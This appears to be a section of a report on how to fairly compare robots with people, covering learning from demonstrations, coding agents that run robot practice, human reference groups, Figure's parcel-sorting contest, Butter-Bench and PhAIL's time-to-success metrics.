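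These results are impressive, even though the tasks are simple. But GEN-1.5 had been pretraining for over eight months, and the company did not check what the pretraining data contained before choosing the tasks. Ten training steps changed the model's weights by less than 0.15%, which suggests it already had most of what it needed. Generalist describes the process as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows". To measure how much the robot learned from the demonstration, an evaluator would also have to run the same trials without the demonstration.

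How much a demonstration helps can also depend on the robot's earlier training. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues recorded three to five hours of people doing each of several household tasks and added the recordings to a robot's fine-tuning data. Success rose from 32% to 71% at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen, and from 25% to 50% at tidying a dresser in a new home. The recordings helped only when the model had already been pretrained on a wide enough range of robot data. Because three hours of video can help one robot a lot and another hardly at all, this is a further reason not to add the parts of a budget together.

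### Robots that practise under a coding agent

In the studies so far, people supplied most of the experience. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) let coding agents run the robots' practice instead. A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs software.

To set up each task, people record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts, and the agent uses these to write a program that judges success. The agent also writes software to put the objects back after each attempt, and people check the results. The agent then works alone, reading research papers, rewriting the training code, running the robot, studying the recordings of what went wrong and trying again.

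Policies developed this way reached a 99% success rate on tasks including pushing a T-shaped block into position, putting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie. The pin policy reached a 100% success rate sooner than a leading method that relies on human help during training. In one experiment, three agents had to solve the block task by writing control programs. All three succeeded in simulation, but two failed on the physical robot.

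The 99% success rate allows up to eight retries per trial. If attempts were independent, a robot with only a 40% chance of success on each one could reach 99% this way. Xiao and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that recovering from mistakes is part of being reliable, since each retry starts from whatever state the last failure left. That is reasonable for putting pins in a box, where missing a hole wastes a few seconds, but much less so for pouring coffee. For either task, people should get the same number of retries as the robot.

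In the pin task, the software that resets the scene also picks up the pin and holds it over the hole before the policy takes over. This concentrates practice on the hardest part of the task, but the policy's score covers only that part.

#### Clock time and robot time

Adding robots reduced the hours needed for learning but increased the total robot time. Going from one robot to eight cut the time to reach the top score from about five hours to two for the block task, and from more than 90 minutes to about 40 for the pins. For the block task, total robot time rose from about five robot-hours to about 16, because eight robots each worked for two hours.

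These figures overstate the amount of practice because the robots stood idle while the agents read logs and wrote code. The idle share grew with the size of the fleet, and language-model use grew faster than the number of robots. A developer in a hurry might accept the idle time and extra language-model use, but sample efficiency has to be measured by robot time and the number of attempts.

After the pin experiments, the agents wrote down what they had learned, and the researchers gave these notes to agents starting a new task, which was to insert graphics cards into a motherboard. This is a useful form of transfer, but it means that the budget for the second task includes the experiments on the first.

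In *Import AI 463*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark points out that this approach works only for tasks that software can score and reset. A program can reset a pin-insertion task by pulling the pin out of the hole, but it cannot undo cracking an egg. Each attempt at cooking would use up ingredients, and a person might have to clean up.

Whether the agent's experiments count as the robot's own practice or as engineering depends on the claim. They count as practice if the customer's robot comes with the agent and can repeat the whole process for a new task. They count as engineering if only the developer uses the agent. The experiments used models from the first half of 2026, and newer models may need fewer attempts.

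### How many attempts people need

People often solve an unfamiliar physical problem within a few tries. Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum measured this with a computer game called Virtual Tools in *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (2019). The player chooses one of three unfamiliar objects and places it somewhere in a two-dimensional scene. The physics simulation then runs, and the player wins if a red object ends up in a green area. Otherwise the scene resets and the player can try again.

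Ninety-four people attempted 14 puzzles each. On average, they solved 81% of the puzzles and made 4.5 attempts per puzzle, ranging from 1.5 for the easiest to 9.4 for the hardest. Placing an object on a screen requires almost no manual skill, so these figures are evidence about physical reasoning rather than about learning to use one's hands.

Prior knowledge probably explains much of this speed. Allen and colleagues built a computer model of the players that starts with an approximate physics simulator and a tendency to place tools above or below movable objects. The model simulates several placements before each attempt and updates its plans using both the simulated and the real results. It averaged 4.2 attempts, close to the human figure, but only because its designers had built in knowledge of physics.

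Imagined attempts make experience hard to count. If a robot practises 10,000 times in a simulator before its first physical attempt, most evaluators would count that practice as part of its experience. A person may also rehearse an action mentally, but nobody can count the rehearsals. An evaluator can at least record how long the robot and the person each had to think before acting.

#### Practice and speed

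People keep getting faster at a task long after they can do it reliably. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist E. R. F. W. Crossman, who in 1959 published data on ten women operating cigar-making machines. The more cigars a worker had made, the less time each one took, and the improvement continued, very slightly, even beyond ten million cigars (Rosenbaum and Janczyk, 2019, *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman*). The workers had different amounts of experience, so some of the trend might be due to slower workers leaving the job.

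Crossman described the pattern with an equation now known as the power law of practice:

T = a × P^(−b) + c

T is the time the task takes and P is the number of times the person has done it. The constants a, b and c depend on the task, and c is the time that practice cannot remove. If b is 0.2 and c is zero, each doubling of practice cuts the time by 13%. Each doubling requires twice as many repetitions as the one before, so progress seems to slow.

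Many other tasks fit the same equation. In one laboratory experiment, people pressed combinations of ten buttons to match ten lights, and their times followed a power law over more than 75,000 trials. The psychologists Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom attributed the pattern to chunking, in which people learn to treat familiar combinations as single units.

The power law may partly result from averaging. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort re-examined the evidence in 2000 and found that an exponential curve fitted individual people's data better, while the power law fitted averages over many people. The learning rate stays constant in an exponential curve but falls over time in a power law. Rosenbaum and Janczyk showed by simulation that the trial-and-error process Crossman proposed can produce data that fit either curve. Individual learning may also come in steps. The Psychonomic Society's *Power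 Steps to Perfection* describes a search for sudden jumps in the learning curves of about 25,000 people who had each completed more than 500 trials of online tasks.

A robot test should keep each person's learning curve as well as the average. If five people learn to open a box on their second attempt and five others on their tenth, the average success rate is 50% from the second attempt to the ninth, even though each person went directly from failing to succeeding.

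The comparison also has to use the same measure for people and robots. Robot learning curves usually show success rates, while the power law describes how long a task takes. An adult might fold a towel correctly on the first try and then get faster for years. A robot could match that person's success rate after an hour of demonstrations and still be much slower.

#### Learning to walk

Learning a basic skill such as walking can take a lot of experience. For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), Karen Adolph and colleagues recorded infants aged 12 to 19 months during free play. The infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. The Daily Mail's *Mini marathons* gives daily totals of 14,208 steps and 102 falls, which equal six hours at those rates. Over a month, those daily totals would add up to about 426,000 steps and 3,000 falls.

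Some of this experience transfers poorly. Infants who learned to avoid steep slopes while crawling often walk straight over the edge once they start walking. Counting every hour of a person's life would therefore overstate the amount of experience that helps with a given task.

The practice is also extremely varied, since infants constantly turn, stop and change direction. Researchers cannot ethically raise one group of infants on straight paths to test whether this variety matters, so *Variety Wins* studied the question with soccer-playing robots and, as its title indicates, favoured varied practice. Similarly, Dreczkowski and colleagues' conventional policy improved with a wider range of tasks.

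#### Testing people and robots on the same task

Few studies, if any, have counted how much experience people and physical robots each need to learn the same unfamiliar manual task. *Variety Wins* used robots to study infants and did not compare the two. Dreczkowski and colleagues cite evidence that primates can learn manual tasks from fewer than five demonstrations, but those tasks differed from the ones their robot learned.

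An evaluator could compare robots and people directly using the tea box that opens when someone slides a peg. Three groups of adults would see zero, one or five demonstrations respectively, as would fresh copies of the robot's model. The adults and the robot would then have ten attempts each. The adults need separate groups because a person who has seen the box open cannot forget it, whereas the evaluator can restore the robot to its earlier state.

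The demonstrations would still differ. A person can learn by watching someone else's hands, but most policies need a recording of a robot's movements, which contains exact positions that a human viewer never receives. The evaluator could run the test once with a robot recording and once with an ordinary video, if the robot can learn from one.

### Whether earlier experience should count

Comparing an adult's few attempts with a robot's hundreds of demonstrations can seem unfair. By the age of 30, a person who is awake 16 hours a day has been awake for about 175,000 hours, and has spent many of them handling objects with the same pair of hands. Toyota's 1,700 hours of pretraining data equal about three and a half months of waking life. If the robot needs 34 demonstrations to learn something that an adult learns in two, the adult's earlier experience may be the reason.

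That argument is much weaker for the most heavily trained models. GEN-1's half a million hours are almost three times as long as the 30-year-old's waking life, and Liber-0's 2.2 million hours are more than 12 times as long. These models learn from recordings of a large number of people, and many also build on models trained on text and images from the web, so their training covers more kitchens than any adult has seen.

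An hour of recordings differs from an hour of life, though, and it is hard to say which is worth more. People feel the weight of an object and find out what happens when they squeeze it too hard. A model that learns from recordings gets someone else's movements, often made with a different kind of hand. But a collection of recordings can consist almost entirely of manual work, while people spend much of their time talking, reading or sitting still.

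Which experience to count also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who buys a robot has to provide only the task-specific experience, so that is the amount that matters to them. Pretraining happened before the purchase, just as a new worker's childhood learning happened before they were hired. A researcher who wants to know whether robots learn as efficiently as people has to count pretraining too. Chollet's formula, for example, counts both priors and experience.

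#### How the ranking changes

The table compares four learners that all reach an 80% success rate on the same new task. The task and the task-specific figures are invented, but the three robots are loosely based on GEN-1.5, Toyota's pretrained policy and Toyota's single-task policy. The table uses GEN-1's half a million hours as the heavily pretrained robot's earlier experience.

| Learner | Task-specific experience | Earlier experience | Rank by task-specific experience | Rank by all experience |
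|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult aged 30 | 3 minutes | 175,000 hours | 1 | 3 |
| Heavily pretrained robot | 5 minutes | 500,000 hours | 2 | 4 |
| Lightly pretrained robot | 1 hour | 1,700 hours | 3 | 2 |
| Single-task robot | 8 hours | None | 4 | 1 |

The adult ranks first and the single-task robot last when only task-specific experience counts. If all experience counts, the single-task robot ranks first by a wide margin because it needed only eight hours in total. But it can do only one task and would have to start from nothing on the next. Counting all of a learner's experience against a single task therefore penalises learners whose experience prepared them for many tasks.

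One can correct for this by dividing the earlier experience among all the tasks it helps with. If every learner except the single-task robot can use its earlier experience for 1,000 tasks, the lightly pretrained robot needs 2.7 hours per task and moves into first place. The single-task robot still needs eight hours, while the adult needs 175 and the heavily pretrained robot 500. With a million tasks, the heavily pretrained robot would need only about 35 minutes per task and would overtake the lightly pretrained one. The ranking therefore depends on how many tasks each learner could go on to learn, which nobody knows.

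The comparison also depends on which hours are relevant. If only 1% of the adult's waking life helped with the task, the relevant earlier experience would be 1,750 hours, about the same as the lightly pretrained robot's. The same uncertainty applies to the robots, since recordings of people stacking boxes may do little to help a robot open a jar.

A company can install one trained model in 10,000 robots, while every person has to grow up separately. Half a million hours of training would then average 50 hours per robot. Copying is a big commercial advantage, but it doesn't affect how efficiently the model learned.

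An evaluator can avoid most of these difficulties by ranking learners on task-specific experience and describing their earlier experience next to the ranking. The example claim about kitchen work does roughly this, since it limits the data for each task and requires the developer to disclose the rest. An evaluator might report, for example, that after one demonstration and ten attempts, the robot opened the box as often as adults did, and that its pretraining included 500,000 hours of recordings, 12 of which show similar latches. Readers can then take into account any unfair advantage they think the robot or the adults had from earlier experience.

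## Choosing the people to compare with

Whether a robot scores above or below human level can depend on the choice of human reference, such as what equipment the people use. Suppose the kitchen robot opens the new tea box in 14 of 20 trials. Adults using their own hands might open it in 19 of 20, which would put the robot below human level. The same adults might open it in only 10 of 20 when they teleoperate the robot, which would put the robot above human level.

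Even with the same group of people, the result can also depend on how many examples are given. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, compared 134 people with an image classifier at sorting strange computer-generated objects. On the harder trials, after five examples of a kind of object, the classifier was right 79.6% of the time and the people 71.9%. After one example, the people were right 70.4% of the time and the classifier 36.7%. A developer who reported only the five-example result could have claimed better-than-human performance.

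### Bare hands or the robot's own body

Comparing a robot with people who use their bare hands tests the whole robot, including its hardware. A factory owner choosing between a robot and a worker needs this comparison, because the worker won't be using a two-fingered gripper. But if the robot does worse, the evaluator cannot tell whether its policy is poor or its gripper is too clumsy for the job.

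When people teleoperate the same robot, both sides use the same body, so the comparison tests control and judgement. But teleoperation also handicaps the people. They usually cannot feel what the gripper touches, they have to judge depth from camera images, and they work much more slowly than they would by hand. Some operators move a second pair of arms that the robot copies, while others click buttons on a web page, and a bad interface lowers the human score.

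An evaluator who compares a robot both with people working by hand and with people teleoperating the same robot can estimate how much of its shortfall comes from its body. If people succeed in 98% of trials by hand and 80% by teleoperation, and the robot's policy succeeds in 60%, then roughly 18 points are due to the body and the interface and 20 to the policy. The division is rough because an awkward interface hampers people but not the policy. The PhAIL benchmark has both a teleoperated and a bare-handed reference.

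An inexpensive option in between is for a person to do the task with the robot's gripper held in one hand, as people already do to record some training data. The person keeps their natural speed and some sense of touch but can't handle objects with their fingers.

A programmer is the closest human equivalent of a language-model agent that controls a robot by writing code. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none a robotics expert, programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Four, chosen at random, worked as a team with access to the model Claude, and they took about half as long as the team without it. The study aimed to measure how much Claude helped people, but the team without it could also serve as a human reference for an agent doing the same job alone.

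### Skill, practice, time and information

The natural comparison for a claim that a robot can adapt to unfamiliar work is with people who have never done the task, but a claim that it can do a job should be tested against people who do that job. RoboDojo's human scores, for instance, come from expert operators. Experts are a less useful reference if they also recorded the robot's demonstrations, because the robot could then match them just by copying them well.

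First attempts test how people and robots cope with something new, while later attempts also test how fast they learn. Because people keep getting faster with practice for years, a human score means little unless the evaluator states how much practice came before it. People and robots should also get the same practice. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that each language model in Artificial Analysis' test with a simulated humanoid had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself. People compared with those models should also get five practice runs per task and be allowed to take notes.

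Testing a sample of people, rather than one person, shows how much people differ, which readers need to know to interpret "human-level". Reporting that a robot did better than 12 of 20 home cooks is more informative than reporting that it beat their average, because two very bad cooks could have lowered the average.

Equal time limits make speed part of the comparison. An evaluator who cares only about judgement can limit the number of actions instead, so that a slow operator isn't penalised for taking time to think. Information is harder to equalise. A person who has cooked in the test kitchen before knows where the cups are, and a robot in a simulator may receive exact distances that a person has to estimate from a picture.

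### Performance and competence

The distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965, makes these choices easier. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction. Psychologists who study infants have long had to account for it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect unsupported objects to fall, but their poor control of their hands hides this knowledge.

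Allowing for physical limits does not always reveal hidden knowledge. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, possibly because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore taught a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This is much better evidence that chimpanzees and humans differ in their ability to learn language than a failure to speak would have been.

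Firestone recommends three ways to make a comparison fairer, and all of them apply to robots:

- **Limit the machine like a person.** An evaluator could remove the robot's extra cameras and give it a single view from head height.
- **Limit the person like the machine.** Firestone and a colleague did this with images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that an image classifier labels confidently as, say, a crossword puzzle. The classifier had to pick from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to pick from a short list, they chose the machine's label more often than chance would predict. Teleoperation does the same for robots.
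- **Fit the task to each side.** A rat works for water and a student for money. A robot with a wide gripper might get a proportionally larger cup.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, first posted in 2024, applies the same distinction to language models.

A buyer may not care whether a robot drops plates because of its policy or its fingers, since it is no more useful in a kitchen either way. Firestone would probably agree, since he is asking whether machines think as people do and treats the engineering goal as a separate matter. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) take the buyer's view in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*. They let language models control a pair of physical arms for at most 40 actions per trial. More actions would almost certainly have raised the completion rates, but they kept the limit because a robot that takes twenty minutes over a small task is of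 little practical use.

Performance, then, is the right thing to measure for a claim about useful work. But when an obstacle to performance is easy to remove, buyers and regulators also have reason to care about competence. In a separate experiment by Robocurve, which Laurente-Ticong describes, GPT-6 Astra had to stand three bottles upright with physical arms. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original control software and in all ten with modified software, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. A regulator who saw only the first result would have underestimated what the same model could do after a software change.

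A developer can blame any failure on the robot's gripper, but teleoperation can test that explanation. If a person can do the task by teleoperating the same robot, the gripper was good enough, and the failure is evidence against the policy or its harness. If skilled operators also fail, the evaluator should probably change the task.

Leet and colleagues' bottle task shows why this check is useful. In 180 trials across nine models, the arms stood one bottle upright six times and never managed two. The arms had to stretch almost fully to reach the bottles, and the software limited how far the grippers could tilt. Leet and colleagues could not say whether more actions would have helped. A few trials by a person using the same controls would have shown whether the task was feasible.

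### Running the human trials

Human scores are often the weakest part of a comparison. Cowley and colleagues found well-known language benchmarks that did not report how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them or how much their scores varied. One claim that an image classifier had exceeded human performance relied on a single person. Cowley and colleagues' framework and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, cover many of the same topics. Neither deals with robots, but most of their advice also applies to robot tests.

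Cowley and colleagues exclude members of the research team from taking part, since they have their own ideas about how the task should go. A robot test should also exclude the developer's employees, who may know the objects and may want the robot to win.

People and robots should face the same objects in the same starting positions. Experimenters can use reference images like those in the Toyota study to reproduce these positions for people as well as for policies. If people cannot do as many trials as the robot, they should do a representative selection of the robot's trials.

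**Fatigue and order.** Robots don't get tired the way people do, although their motors heat up and their batteries run down. If the claim includes endurance, people should work a full shift. Otherwise they should work in short sessions, with the tasks in a different random order for each person, so that no task always comes last.

A few people should try the test first as a pilot. Their mistakes will show whether the instructions are clear. For teleoperation, the pilot also shows how long people need to practice with the controls before scoring starts. Without that practice, the first few scored trials would mostly measure how quickly people get used to the controls.

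**Pay and consent.** Participants need fair pay and a way to withdraw, and the study needs approval from an ethics board where the rules require it. Physical tests add the risk of injury from a moving robot arm or from hours of repetitive work.

Cowley and colleagues also advise asking people how hard they found the task. If teleoperators score low and report that the robot did not respond as they intended, the interface is probably the cause.

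### Butter-Bench: the same robot for people and models

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could direct a delivery robot in an office. The robot was a small wheeled machine with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms, so the models never had to control a grasp. The models used a set of tools for actions such as driving a certain distance, taking a photo, going to a point on the map or sending a message.

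*LLM robots can't pass butter*, an account by the company behind the test, compares LLMs with three people who did the same tasks with the same tools. The people worked through a web page and didn't know the tasks or the layout beforehand. The account says they steered the robot "in the same exact way an LLM would". Each model attempted each task five times.

| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best of the six models |
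|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds butter | 100% | 40% | 80% |
| Notice that the recipient has left their desk | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 67% | 20% | 20% |
| Plan a route in stages of at most four metres | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| Do a whole delivery within 15 minutes | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 95% | 40% | 40% |

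People and models controlled the same robot with the same tools, so the gap came from how each side used the photos, the map and the messages, not from physical ability. One model, Grok 4, announced that the butter had arrived, then left six seconds later. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude Opus 4.1's 60% on route planning to luck, because repeated failed attempts happened to carry the robot round a corner.

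The human score is less reliable than the comparison as a whole. The paper describes the participants only as three human operators. If each tried every task once, a single failure explains the 67% for waiting, and one more would have reduced it to 33%. The paper also reports only 50% human success on tasks that depend on confirmation, and suggests that its messaging system was partly to blame. Still, three people were enough to show that one task was harder than it looked. If the researchers had assumed that anyone could do it, they would have held the models to a standard that people did not meet. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls the bias of judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation".

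The models were below human level at completing the tasks, but on every task their successful trials took less time than the people's. Sharrock and colleagues expected the models to be faster because they had designed the interface for language models. Someone who carried the butter over themselves would presumably have beaten both the models and the people using the interface.

The 40% is also a result for models from 2025. Newer models can do physical work that Butter-Bench left out. In Leet and colleagues' test of October 2026, the five strongest models each stacked bowls with physical arms in at least 70% of trials, and the best average progress scores over six tasks were 45% to 48%. They estimated that the top score had been doubling about every 54 days since July. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100, including partial credit, when controlling a simulated humanoid in Artificial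 Analysis' test, although none of the nine models tested got any laundry into the washing machine. These scores can't be compared with the 95% that people achieved in Butter-Bench because the robots, tasks and scoring are different. A new comparison would require people to operate the robots in these newer tests.

### Figure's parcel contest

In May 2026 the robot maker Figure AI streamed a ten-hour contest between its humanoid robots and one of its interns. Each side had to find the barcode on each parcel and place the parcel barcode-down on a conveyor belt. According to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*, the intern sorted 12,924 parcels, one every 2.79 seconds, and the robots sorted 12,732, one every 2.83 seconds. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said that no human would ever win again.

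The comparison was bare-handed, so it tested the whole system. A humanoid robot came within 1.5% of a person over a full shift, which is impressive. The margin was about nine minutes of work, but it depends heavily on the rules.

The intern took the breaks that Californian law provides, a 30-minute lunch and two ten-minute rests, according to InfoCity's *Человекоподобные роботы Figure AI отработали более суток в режиме непрерывной автономности* (2026). If he used all 50 minutes, he sorted a parcel every 2.55 seconds while working, about 11% more parcels per hour than the robots. That rate is the better measure of manual skill, while a warehouse manager would prefer the total for the shift.

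#### Three robots in turn

The robots' side worked without breaks because three robots took turns at the conveyor belt. ForkLog's *Figure AI's Robots Defeated by Human in Parcel Sorting Contest* (2026) reports that one robot replaced another after about an hour and that the next change came more than three hours later. A battery lasts about four hours. The contest therefore compared one person with a team of three robots, only one of which worked at a time.

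A single robot would have had to stop and recharge. If charging took an hour (an assumed figure), it could have worked for eight of the ten hours and sorted about 10,200 parcels, and the intern would have won easily. An evaluator could also have let three people take turns. Soha's *Sinh viên đánh bại robot sau 10 tiếng thi phân loại* reports that the intern finished with blistered fingers and a nearly numb left arm, so rested replacements might well have been faster.

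The robots' advantage grows over a longer period. In a 200-hour run, three robots sorted 249,560 parcels, or one every 2.89 seconds, only 2% slower than in the contest. Keeping one place staffed day and night takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each, so by that measure the three robots did the work of about four people.

#### One person and one task

The intern worked in visual design. Experienced parcel sorters might be much faster, and another intern might be slower. If we also assume that sorting speeds have a standard deviation of 10% between people, Figure would have needed about 170 participants to estimate the average speed to within 1.5%. With one participant, nobody can tell whether the robots are slightly faster than a typical person, slightly slower or much slower. The intern also worked for Figure, whose robots he was racing, though his injuries suggest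 that he tried hard.

Accuracy matters as much as speed in this job, because a parcel with its barcode facing up may have to go round again. Ayanna Howard, dean of engineering at Ohio State University, told reporters that the robots still placed some parcels the wrong way up and let others fall off the belt. She did not consider them ready for real use. Judging whether the robots or the people did better work would require error rates for both, as well as the totals.

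The contest is weak evidence of general ability, however one counts the parcels. Figure had already been streaming video of its robots doing this work, so the task was not new to them, and it consists of one short routine repeated thousands of times. To test adaptability, an evaluator could have changed the job halfway through the shift, for example by asking both sides to put fragile parcels in a separate bin, and measured how long each side took to adjust.

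### What to report about the people

A developer who has tested no people should say so and explain why, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires in its own field, and should avoid the phrase "human-level". If the developer has tested people, readers need at least the items below. The example uses invented results and continues the claim about kitchen work.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| People | 20 adults who cook at home every week |
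| Recruitment | Newspaper advertisement, with hourly pay; nobody works for the developer or the evaluator |
| Body and equipment | Bare hands and the same utensils as the robot |
| Instructions and information | The same written instruction as the robot; nobody had seen the kitchen before |
| Practice | One unscored attempt per task |
| Trials | Each person does all 20 tasks once, in random order, over two days; starting positions match the robot's |
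| Scoring and time limit | The same rule and the same judges for both sides; ten minutes per task |
| Result | Average success rate 94%, with individuals between 80% and 100%; median time 2.5 minutes; separate results for each task |
| Known differences | People could feel the utensils and remembered earlier tasks; the robot started every trial from the same state |

If the robot's success rate were 88%, this table would support the claim that it came within six points of home cooks who were new to the kitchen. The table would not support a comparison with professional cooks or with people teleoperating the same robot.

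## Scoring speed and reliability against people

In the invented kitchen comparison, the robot's success rate was within six percentage points of the home cooks', whose median time was 2.5 minutes. The success rates would be just as close if the robot usually took nine of the ten minutes allowed, but few people would want a robot that slow in their kitchen.

### What one time limit hides

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, advises evaluators to state the time limit, what counts as completion and how they treat retries. But even with all this stated, a success rate only counts the trials completed within the limit.

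In the invented example below, a teleoperator and two robots each make five attempts to move a spoon from one bin to another.

| | Seconds to success in each trial | Success within 15 s | Within 30 s | Within 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperator | 9, 11, 11, 13, 16 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Fast robot | 8, 10, 12, dropped, dropped | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Slow robot | 20, 25, 28, 40, 52 | 0% | 60% | 100% |

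The robots tie with a 30-second limit, the fast one wins with 15 seconds, and the slow one wins with 60. Reporting the average time of successful trials as well does not settle which robot is better. The fast robot would average ten seconds and the slow one 33, but those averages would leave out the two dropped spoons.

### The distribution of time to success

Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, proposes keeping all the times. The evaluator plots the share of trials that have succeeded by each moment, a curve known as the cumulative distribution function:

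F(t) = probability that T ≤ t

T is the time a trial takes to succeed. The height of the curve at 30 seconds is the success rate with a 30-second limit, so the curve gives the success rate for every time limit. The fast robot's curve reaches 60% at 12 seconds and stays there. The slow robot's curve starts to rise at 20 seconds and reaches 100% at 52 seconds.

If a spoon falls to the floor, out of the robot's reach, the time is recorded as infinite. The curve therefore levels off below 100%, and the remaining gap is the rate of unrecoverable failures. A missed grasp adds only a few seconds to the time, because the robot can try again.

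Some trials run out of time while the robot is still working. Arkhangelskiy handles these with the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics for patients who leave a study early. Suppose four trials end in a success at 10 seconds, a cut-off at 20, a success at 30 and a success at 50. After 10 seconds, three-quarters of the trials are unfinished. At 30 seconds, one of the two trials still running succeeds, so the estimated unfinished share halves to 37.5% and the estimated success rate is 62.5%. Counting the cut-off trial as a failure would give 50%, and leaving it out would give 67%.

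The method assumes that a trial cut off at 20 seconds had the same prospects of finishing as the others still running at that point. This could overstate the performance of a robot that was stuck rather than slow, for example because the last spoon lay in a corner it could not reach.

### Human-relative throughput

To compare a robot with people in a single number, Arkhangelskiy first calculates the restricted mean time. This is the average time to success, except that any time longer than a cap, τ, counts as τ:

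restricted mean time = ∫₀^τ (1 − F(t)) dt

The score, which he calls human-relative throughput, is then a ratio:

human-relative throughput = people's restricted mean time ÷ robot's restricted mean time

His cap is 240 seconds, so an unrecoverable failure counts as 240 seconds. For the invented trials, the calculation is short:

- **Teleoperator:** (9 + 11 + 11 + 13 + 16) ÷ 5 = 12 seconds
- **Fast robot:** (8 + 10 + 12 + 240 + 240) ÷ 5 = 102 seconds, which gives 12 ÷ 102 = 12%
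- **Slow robot:** (20 + 25 + 28 + 40 + 52) ÷ 5 = 33 seconds, which gives 12 ÷ 33 = 36%

The slow robot scores three times as high because it never drops anything. But with a cap of 60 seconds, the fast robot's mean time falls to 30 seconds, its score rises to 40%, and it moves ahead. The cap in effect sets how much time a failure counts for. Four minutes may be about right if somebody has to walk over and restart the robot, but it is too long if a nearby worker can put the spoon back in a few seconds.

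Dividing by the human time partly corrects for difficulty, because towels that are hard to grasp slow down both the teleoperator and the robot.

### The first PhAIL results

PhAIL (Physical AI Leaderboard) opened in March 2026 and is run by Positronic Robotics, a company that helps developers make robots work with AI. In its test, a single arm with a two-fingered gripper moves items one at a time from one bin to another. Positronic Robotics says in its press release, *Is Physical AI Ready?* (2026), that it chose this task because warehouses and factories repeat it thousands of times a day.

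The objects are wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries. A typical trial has eight items and a limit of 30 seconds per item, or four minutes in all. Arkhangelskiy's analysis covers about 990 trials, 396 of them by people teleoperating the same arm. Positronic fine-tuned four policies on the same 449 demonstrations, which last about 13 hours. It used each developer's default settings, and other settings might have changed the ranking.

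Besides the restricted mean and human-relative throughput, the table gives the success rate per item within 30 seconds and the chance that a randomly chosen placement by the robot is quicker than a randomly chosen one by the teleoperator. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Arkhangelskiy's main results give no 30-second rate for SmolVLA.

| System | Restricted mean time | Human-relative throughput | Success within 30 s | Chance of beating the teleoperator |
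|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperator | 10.5 s (10.3–10.8) | 100% | – | – |
| π0.5 | 77.7 s (69.2–87.0) | 13.8% (12.2–15.7) | 47% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 s (69.0–86.4) | 13.3% (12.0–15.2) | 51% | 9.5% |
| ACT | 100.9 s (85.8–117.6) | 10.5% (9.2–13.2) | 44% | 13.4% |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 s (147.0–185.6) | 6.4% (5.7–7.5) | – | 2.7% |

The best policies were about seven times slower per item than the teleoperator. They fell furthest behind on the slowest placements, so fixing whatever goes wrong with awkward items would probably help more than making the arm move faster.

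Which policy comes first depends on the measure. π0.5 leads on human-relative throughput, GR00T on the restricted mean and the 30-second success rate, and ACT in the race against the teleoperator. ACT's curve crosses the others. Like the fast robot in the invented example, ACT makes more very quick placements, which win races, but it also loses more items outside the bins (5.7%, compared with 4.2% for π0.5 and 3.5% for GR00T).

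#### Compared with bare hands

People working with their own hands are much faster than the teleoperator. *Introducing PhAIL*, Positronic Robotics' launch post, gives the number of items each moved per hour.

| | Items per hour | Compared with bare hands |
|---|---|---|
| Person, bare hands | 1,331 | 100% |
| Person, teleoperating | 330 | 25% |
| π0.5 | 64 | 5% |

People were about four times slower operating the robot than working by hand, and π0.5 was about five times slower than a person operating the robot. π0.5 therefore worked at about 5% of the speed of a person working by hand, which is the relevant figure for a warehouse manager. It also needed human help about every four minutes, so someone would have had to stay nearby.

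π0.5 reaches 19% of the teleoperator's rate by items per hour but only 13.8% by human-relative throughput. The main reason is probably that items per hour includes no extra penalty for a lost item.

#### Practised objects

Positronic acknowledges that every item in this first release also appeared in the training data. The results therefore show speed and reliability on a practised job, and give almost no evidence of how the policies cope with novelty. Performance also followed the amount of practice. Averaged over the four policies, the robot moved 71 spoons an hour after 340 minutes of spoon demonstrations, but 35 batteries after 134 minutes. But spoons may just be easier to pick up than batteries, and four kinds of object are too few to separate the two explanations.

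### Faster than the teleoperator, but less reliable

By late November 2026, the PhAIL leaderboard listed a model that made 3.08 successful placements a minute, 68% more than the 1.83 made by a person teleoperating the same robot. The model was less reliable, at 71.2% against the teleoperator's 94.7%. Its speed relative to the teleoperator had changed since the spring, but it is unclear by how much. The teleoperator made 5.5 placements a minute at launch, so the task or the way of counting has evidently changed too.

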